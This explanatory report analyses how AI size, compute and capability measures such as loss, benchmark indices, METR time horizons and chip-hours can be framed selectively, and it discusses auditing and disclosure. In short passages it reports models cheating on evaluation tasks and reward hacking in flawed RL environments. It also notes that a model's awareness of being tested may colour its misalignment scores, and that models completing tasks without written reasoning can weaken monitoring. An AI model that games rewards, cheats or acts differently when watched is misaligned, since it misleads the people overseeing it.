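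On 5 December, METR published a possible explanation for the second mismatch. Techkoll reports that METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. One model may improve steadily as it writes more, by checking its work and trying other approaches, while another with the same loss gains little. Getting better at this raises benchmark scores even if loss hardly changes. It can affect ECI and MCI because they let models use output tokens flexibly.

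On this account, capability depends on both the base model and the use of output tokens, and OpenAI's progress has moved from one to the other. Suppose each contributes points to a capability score:

| Period | From better base models | From better use of output tokens | Total rise per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 and 2025 | 2 points | 12 points | 14 points |
| 2026 | 10 points | 4 points | 14 points |

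The numbers are invented, but they show how the base model could improve five times as fast without a break in the capability trend. For this to happen, progress in the use of output tokens would have to slow down just as pretraining sped up. That could happen if OpenAI moved researchers and chips back to pretraining, or if the easiest gains from reasoning were gone, but it would be a coincidence for the two changes to cancel out.

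METR describes the note as unfinished research that has had less review than its reports. Researchers could test the idea by giving old and new models the same fixed number of output tokens. If METR is right, scores under a tight limit should follow loss more closely than ECI does. Results on WeirdML V2, which limits what models can do, hint at this because scores did not accelerate when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI suggests a different reason for the lack of acceleration, that developers hadn't aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of task.

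### What happens when loss becomes a limit

OpenAI published its loss figures when nothing depended on them. A limit would give developers a reason to make their loss look worse, and Kaplan's second objection is that this would be easy and have almost no downside. 机器之心 lists several of the methods he describes. A developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, let the format of its training data diverge from the test's, or switch to a design such as text diffusion, which doesn't learn by predicting the next token. Each can raise the measured loss without weakening the model that comes out of reinforcement learning.

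Customers never use the base model, so a worse loss doesn't reduce the developer's sales. But to lower its capability score, a company would have to sell a worse product or report false results, and an auditor would be more likely to catch it. A developer could also move ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning stage, where a limit on pretraining loss wouldn't apply. A rule about pretraining loss therefore needs to define when pretraining ends, and the same boundary problem affects compute totals.

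A company that wants to impress investors has the opposite incentive, to make its loss look low. It could choose a test text that resembles its training data, or report loss per token with a tokenizer that makes many short tokens. Loss measured on a fixed text in a fixed unit is harder to adjust in either direction, but every developer currently chooses its own text and unit.

Kaplan's third objection is that limiting pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. If an environment rewards the wrong behaviour, heavy training can strengthen that behaviour and teach the model to pursue high scores by any means. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has evidence linking flawed environments to some recent incidents.

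Kaplan also presents automated tests of four Claude models that went through the same post-training. The misalignment score, where lower is better, fell as the base models became stronger:

| Model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The pattern is consistent, but it rests on only four models, and Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may partly explain its better behavior. Because the comparison varies the base model and keeps the post-training similar, it doesn't directly test Kaplan's claim about what happens when developers increase reinforcement learning.

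机器之心 reports that OpenAI found that models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning as loss falls. This gives OpenAI a reason to worry about stronger base models, because people who monitor a model by reading its reasoning would have less to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects better base models to make better monitors as well, and thinks restricting only pretraining is the greater risk.

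Both companies have an interest in the outcome. OpenAI's pretraining loss has recently fallen fast, and its proposal would make loss a standard measure for the industry. Anthropic's models have several times become more capable with little change in loss, and the company prefers a set of measures that includes capability after training. These interests do not make either company's arguments wrong, and the GPT-4o and o3 figures are a problem for any limit based on loss alone. Pachocki's proposal already allowed for other measurements, and Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning, so they disagree mainly about how much weight to give loss.

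## Which measures are hardest to frame selectively

A company that wants its model to look small, cheap or fast-improving can often choose a definition that helps, without reporting anything false. Some measures leave much more room for this than others. Four tests help to compare them:

1. How far does the value move under definitions that an honest person could defend?
2. Can someone outside the company check it?
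3. How closely does it follow what the model can do?
4. Is it known before release, while a regulator can still act on it?

The table shows how eight measures do on these tests. A benchmark index combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. A time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete.

| Measure | Movement under defensible definitions | Outside check | Link to capability | Known before release |
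|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Up to 30-fold | Easy for open-weight models only | Weak, except for factual knowledge | Yes |
| Training tokens | 24% from the tokenizer, severalfold from repeated data | Rarely possible | Weak alone | Yes |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 26% from the arithmetic, 15-fold from a teacher | Rough | Fair among models trained in similar ways | Yes |
| Chip-hours | About 5% for one run, far more with research | Partial, through cloud and electricity records | Weak without chip type and utilisation | Yes |
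| Cost | 11-fold | Partial, through audited accounts | Weak | Roughly |
| Loss per byte | Small on one fixed text | Only with the text and the base model | Good for base models, but misses post-training | After pretraining |
| Benchmark index | A few points in level, nearly threefold in acceleration | Possible for public models | Good for the kinds of task tested | To the developer |
| Time horizon | 2.3-fold either way, more for the best models | Partial, because some tasks are private | Good for software tasks with automatic grading | To the developer |

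Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's parameter count is 30 times as large when it includes all parameters instead of only the active ones. Buying DeepSeek's 2,048 chips costs 11 times as much as renting them for one training run.

Chip-hours for a single training run depend least on reporting choices, because counting them requires no decision about which operations to include. They are a poor guide to capability, since a faster chip or a better algorithm gets more out of each hour. Benchmark indices and time horizons track capability much better, but they can't be measured until the model exists, and the choice of tests, models and trend lines can change the result.

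### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

No single benchmark can track progress for long. Early models score close to zero on a hard one, and recent models get nearly everything right on an easy one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks together with item response theory, a method that exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

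*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A program adjusts all three until the expected scores match the real ones as closely as possible. Scores from models tested on both an easy and a hard benchmark show how far apart the two are in difficulty. Epoch AI applied the same formula to individual questions for a separate mathematics index.

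Suppose a is 0.1 for two benchmarks with difficulties of 130 and 155. A model with a capability of 140 should score 73% on the easier one and 18% on the harder one. A model with a capability of 150 should score 88% and 38%. The 10-point difference in capability therefore produces a gap of 15 percentage points on the easier benchmark and 20 on the harder one.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so calling GPT-5 15% more capable would be meaningless. Comparing two rates of progress is safer because their ratio stays the same when the zero or unit changes. But this still assumes that a point represents as much progress at the top of the scale as at the bottom, which depends on the shape of the curve Epoch AI chose.

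The choice of benchmarks also matters. Anthropic calculates its own version of Epoch AI's index, called AECI. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AECI contains more coding and agentic tasks, while Epoch AI's index contains more mathematics. OpenAI's o1 and o3 score 142.5 and 149 on AECI, compared with 142.7 and 147.1 on Epoch AI's index, where the 90% interval for o3 is 145.3 to 148.5. The o1 scores are almost the same, but o3's improvement over o1 is nearly 50% larger on AECI.

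Even with one index, an analyst can describe the same acceleration in several ways. Epoch AI reports that after the first reasoning models appeared, the frontier rose by 14 points per year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning, or 2.3 times as fast. When Epoch AI instead looked for a date at which the trend changed, it found a 90% speed-up in April 2024. METR's time horizons gave a 40% speed-up in October 2024.

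Epoch AI tested how much such choices matter by selecting models in four ways and fitting eight kinds of curve. The first selection kept only models that set a new record, and the second used the main numbered releases of three companies. The third carried the latest record forward day by day, and the fourth filled the gaps between records with straight lines so that frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress. ECI showed an acceleration under all four. But several curves predicted later scores about equally well, so the evidence that progress sped up is much stronger than any estimate of how much.

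Test settings can remove the acceleration altogether, as the tight limits on WeirdML V2 may have done. The evidence is suggestive but fairly weak, because the benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

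1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on an expert's estimate.
2. The model attempts each task six times, with tools and with limits on tokens and time.
3. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, and rescore them where necessary.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the length at which that chance is one half.

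The curve has the same shape as ECI's:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log2(H/t)))

H is the model's 50% horizon, t is the human time for the task, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With b at 0.6 and H at 10 hours, the model should complete 65% of 5-hour tasks and 35% of 20-hour ones. Its 80% horizon is 2 hours, so a company could truthfully advertise a horizon of either 10 hours or 2 hours.

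A horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish much faster than people. Success rates also vary among tasks of that length, rather than all being 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

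Human completion times are a large source of uncertainty. People who give up have probably hit a real difficulty, so averaging only the successes makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. METR suspects an error in the opposite direction, because its contractors lack the background knowledge of someone who does the job every day. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down.

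The time it takes horizons to double is much more stable. It changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations, because an error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every model's horizon without changing the doubling time. One untested possibility is that METR's strongest testers may have taken the hardest tasks, which would make the recorded times for long tasks too short compared with the rest and distort the doubling time.

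The curve used to estimate time horizons is also based on the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without that assumption. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A doubling time measured while models pass through this easier range will make progress look faster than it is.

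The choice of axis also changes the impression. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5 hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. The increase in hours is larger than all earlier progress combined, though it amounts to about 1.3 doublings, a fast but much less dramatic change.

### What happens when models outgrow the tests

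The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range that covers more than a year of progress at a doubling time of four months. The interval is so wide because the model passed most of the tasks, leaving few failures for estimating the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Small decisions have large effects in this range. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its fitting method in March, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks of the most relevant lengths in an older version of the suite, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a horizon considerably. A developer could get those successes by training on similar machine learning and cybersecurity problems. The model would really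 improve on those tasks, but its longer horizon would be a misleading sign of improvement elsewhere.

METR has since extended the tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) and warned that these abilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the additions include much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Judgement tasks are harder to train for, but people have to grade them, which makes the results harder for others to reproduce.

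Success on automatically graded tasks can also exaggerate how useful a model is at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard expected of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared companies' internal measurements with horizons inferred from ECI. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

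Naam's comparison mixes different kinds of work, so it doesn't prove that METR's measurements are wrong. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across the economy. It is therefore a mistake to quote a time horizon without naming the tasks it was measured on.

### One chart, several speed-ups

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The public part of its case relied heavily on a chart of AECI scores. The exact ratio mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the earlier pace of progress, if AI is plausibly the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judged that Anthropic had already crossed it. Anthropic had written in its share prospectus only that it "may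 imminently meet" the threshold.

METR's own estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. A forum user then had an AI model redraw the chart in several ways, which dprkay (2026) posted in *dprkay's Shortform*. Together with other published figures, the new versions give quite different answers:

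| Models and trend line | Change in pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including internal ones | About 1.9 times |
| Other companies' models added | 1.4 times |
| A one-off jump at Mythos, then a new slope | 1.63 times |
| The same, with the new slope starting ten weeks later | 1.69 times |
| Public models only, with a jump at Mythos | Possibly no change |

A one-time jump and a faster trend are easy to confuse. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year, jumps by 5 points when a company releases a much larger model, and then rises at the old rate for six months. A straight line from just before the jump to the end rises 12.5 points in half a year, or 25 a year. Analysts could report the same data as a 1.67-fold acceleration or as a single large model with no acceleration.

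Internal models are the best evidence against a jump alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a jump alone could explain the public models' results but argues that the internal models rule it out. Adding the internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders can't test these models, which makes their scores the hardest to check.

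The 1.4 in the table probably reflects timing, because OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. Including OpenAI's earlier acceleration raises the old rate and makes the new one look less exceptional. dprkay gives the recent trend as about 29 points a year. That is 2.1 times Epoch AI's rate for reasoning models and 4.8 times its rate for models without reasoning, although the two indices use different benchmarks. Anthropic's policy limits the choice of baseline by comparing progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.

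METR had better evidence than the chart, including internal figures on training compute, and was confident that faster growth in compute hadn't caused the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". The public chart supports an acceleration of uncertain size, but it is too sensitive to the choice of models to establish that the pace has passed two.

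### Chip-hours for a whole company

A compute total for one model depends on which experiments, teacher models and synthetic data are counted toward it. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a company-wide record, which avoids most of that problem. Each company would log all of its chips' running time, with details of the work. For a research job, the log would list the job's owner, the type and time of chip use, the code and data, and any other jobs or AI agents the job started. For a customer's request, it would list the account, the model and the number of tokens.

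The company would then convert the hours to a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100, and sort them by purpose. Dean and Larsen give this invented example:

| Activity | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results later used in training | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research | 4% |
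| Idle chips | 7% |

Their aim is to verify that companies have moved compute away from making models more capable, but the record would be useful even without an agreement to do that. It includes teacher models, rejected samples and failed experiments, and nobody has to decide which released model they belong to. It doesn't cover data bought from another company, and it can't replace per-model totals where a law requires them.

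Companies have some choice in how they convert between chips. Suppose a company uses 100,000 H100s to serve customers and 100,000 newer chips for research. If a newer chip is 2.5 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic, research accounts for 71% of the company's compute. If the company counts the newer chip as five times as fast because it can also run at a lower precision, the share rises to 83%. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish their conversion ratios.

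Where companies draw the line between capabilities and safety research could also change the figures. Relabelling an eighth of the capabilities research in the example would triple "other research", from 4% to 12%. To limit this, Dean and Larsen classify work as capabilities research if it improves capabilities at all, even when it also helps safety. They suggest publishing the results every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 projects from "other research", chosen at random in proportion to their compute. A mislabelled project that used a tenth of that category's compute would have a 96% chance of appearing in such a sample. An outside auditor would check the report. Companies would publish it somewhere that misreporting carries a penalty, eventually alongside their financial accounts.

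### A minimum report

Developers don't have to agree on one definition of size or compute if they publish enough for readers to convert between definitions. Casper and colleagues recommend itemised reports of compute and cost, and would allow estimates where exact records are missing. For an invented mixture-of-experts model, a short report could contain these entries:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
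| Parameters | 400 billion in total and 20 billion active, including 1 billion in the output table; another 1 billion in the input table |
| Tokens by stage | 20 trillion in pretraining; 4 trillion written and 1 trillion trained on in reinforcement learning |
| Tokenizer | 4 bytes of English per token |
| Hardware for pretraining | 1.7 million H100-hours, 16-bit arithmetic, 40% of the 16-bit peak |
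| Compute by activity | 10^24 FLOP to generate synthetic data, plus the company-wide shares |
| Answering budget | Scores with up to 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens per answer |

A reader can calculate from these entries that pretraining took 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2.7 × 10^24 including reinforcement learning and 3.7 × 10^24 including both reinforcement learning and synthetic data. Leaving out the output table lowers the pretraining figure to 2.3 × 10^24. The chip-hours also give 2.4 × 10^24 for pretraining. The total parameter count shows how much memory the model needs, and the tokenizer entry lets a reader compare amounts of text across companies.

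Publishing parameter counts would take almost no work, because they are in the model's configuration. Anyone can already find them for an open-weight model, but publishing a closed model's active count would let rivals and customers estimate what an answer costs to produce, and so how much profit the company makes on it.

Token counts are also in the training records. A count doesn't identify any book or website, so publishing it should add little copyright risk. The main drawback is that rivals could work out how efficiently the developer trains, a risk few large companies currently accept.

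Once a company has published its active parameter and token counts, its chip-hours are less sensitive than they seem, because they mainly show how well its chips and software work together. DeepSeek has already published chip-hours, precision and utilisation for V3.

Reporting compute by activity would burden companies most. A company would need reliable records of every job, staff to classify them and an auditor to check the result. The figures would also reveal its research priorities, which is the kind of information Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. A company could reveal less by publishing only each activity's share of compute and giving the totals to the auditor.

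Testing a model at several token limits takes comparatively little extra compute. If the full test allows 100,000 tokens per answer and uses them all, repeating it at 10,000 and 1,000 adds at most about 11% to the total tokens. The commercial downside may be larger, because customers would see how much of an impressive score depends on long, expensive answers.

Publishing rounded figures would protect some of the remaining secrets. Rounding a number to one significant figure changes it by at most a third, while even Epoch AI's most confident outside estimates of compute can be off by a factor of 3. An error of a third is too large near a legal threshold, so the regulator would still need the exact figures.
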